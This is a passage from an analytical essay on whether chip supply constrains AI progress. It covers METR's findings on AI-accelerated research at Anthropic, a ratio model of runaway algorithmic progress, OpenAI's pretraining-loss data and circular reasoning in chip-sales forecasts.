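There is also evidence that researchers can find useful improvements with very few chips. METR (2026) studied a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted Muon, a method from this contest for adjusting a model during training. By April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four recent improvements in the contest. It's hard to tell how original these were, because the agents may have seen similar ideas in their training data.

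The years 2024 and 2025 were a partial test of the disagreement. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and continuing to train much larger models, as it had before, would have occupied around half of them for three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a smaller final training run and relied more on reinforcement learning. Yet Epoch AI found that scores on its index of AI capabilities had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This supports the view that new methods can make up for a shortage of compute, though reinforcement learning soon needed large amounts of it too.

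The strongest evidence that AI now speeds up its own development comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out additional compute as the explanation. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

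Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind that 80 percent, so outsiders can't check it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. That observation bears directly on whether a chip shortage would slow research, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time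 change and doesn't show that research has become less dependent on chips.

In the most extreme version of the argument for algorithms, AI improves faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. Davidson explains that in many models this depends on one ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, so each generation of AI researchers produces the next one sooner. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

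Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which the ratio is about 0.95 when researchers and experimental compute grow together, with about two-thirds of the effect coming from researchers. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while compute stayed fixed, the ratio would fall to about 0.64 (0.95 × 0.67), well below the threshold. The estimate is rough, and counting researchers doesn't account for the possibility that AI researchers might choose better experiments than people do. Still, the calculation shows how a chip shortage could prevent runaway progress even if AI did all the research.

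AI agents that do research also need chips to run on, so a developer that assigns a million of them to research has less computing power left for customers and training runs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that better algorithms can make chips more expensive, because each chip then does more valuable work. Rising chip rental prices in early 2026 fit that explanation, though the higher cost of memory probably contributed.

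### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave outsiders a new way to measure progress. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

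OpenAI tests how well its models predict tokens in the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token. A 2026 model had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47 percent, and began to solve open problems in mathematics.

Cotra, who also wrote the 2020 forecast, and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

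Chip supply has grown much more steadily. The world's AI computing capacity has recently risen about 2.6-fold a year. When compute grows at a constant rate and methods don't change, loss normally falls ever more slowly, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. A forecaster who looked only at chip sales would not have expected the acceleration.

Chips may still have been important. OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled in 2025, but it had not yet used this capacity to pretrain a much larger model. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and accumulated computing power at once. On this account, the slow period was as unusual as the fast one. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments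 in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

The data support this explanation. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The factor of seven therefore compares a period of rapid improvement with one that included a long pause.

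Part of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens and may not have corrected for this. It also admits that the amount of test text is small. thezvi doubts that these problems caused the acceleration, which began well after the change.

A fall in loss is also hard to convert into compute, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 15 percent of the distance to that floor. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would then take 13 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero, and about 630 times as much if it is 0.5.

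Pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also warns that loss doesn't reflect this later stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. If they are right, a shortage of chips for pretraining would delay that milestone much less than Whitfill's model suggests.

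Forecasts that extrapolate the loss trend depend heavily on the period they use. OpenAI expects new capabilities of an unknown kind at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate since February 2026 and almost three years at the earlier rate. OpenAI also thinks AI could conceivably bring a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. It acknowledges that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, which is the main reason to think chips could still limit AI research.

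### When AI progress pays for the chips

The calculation so far predicts AI progress from chip supply, but AI progress also affects how many chips companies buy. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing power and makes lenders more willing to finance further purchases. Expected progress also increases spending before any revenue arrives. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on chips and data centres in the hope that METR's time-horizon trend will continue.

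A forecast of chip sales contains a guess about AI progress. Cloud companies order chips because they expect demand for AI, chipmakers plan around those orders, and WSTS members bring those plans to their meetings. A forecaster who then cites the high sales forecast as evidence of rapid AI progress is partly repeating what the buyers believed. If the forecaster and the buyers were optimistic because of the same METR chart, the forecaster is counting that evidence twice.

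Whitfill and colleagues' calculation of delays has this weakness because it relies on OpenAI's spending forecast, which depends on how much the company expects to earn from better models. If progress were slower than expected, OpenAI would probably earn and spend less than planned, which would slow progress further. If progress were faster, OpenAI could earn enough to buy the chips needed to avoid much of the slowdown.

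A forecast can use revenue in more than one place. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider revenue as one way to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to replace human programmers. If a forecaster also uses revenue to project chip supply, the same jump in sales would bring the predicted date closer twice. Both effects may be real, but an error in the revenue forecast would then affect the estimates of both the compute needed and the compute available.

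Circularity can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Suppose AI companies will spend $600 billion on chips if AI improves quickly and $300 billion if it improves slowly. If both are equally likely, the average is $450 billion. A forecaster who used that average in both scenarios would give the slow one 50 percent more chips than it would have and the fast one 25 percent fewer, and so would underestimate how far apart the two outcomes are. It's better to calculate chip purchases separately for each scenario and check that the resulting AI progress would bring in enough revenue to pay for them.

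Chip orders still contain some independent information. The companies that place them risk their own money, and AI developers have seen results from their unreleased models. A large order from a developer with a strong unreleased model is better evidence of AI progress than an order from a cloud company that has seen only public charts.

The problem also grows with the length of the forecast. Factories that already exist largely determine how many AI chips companies can receive in 2027, so news about AI early that year will have little effect on supply. By 2030, chipmakers will have had time to build or cancel new factories, depending on how useful AI has become.
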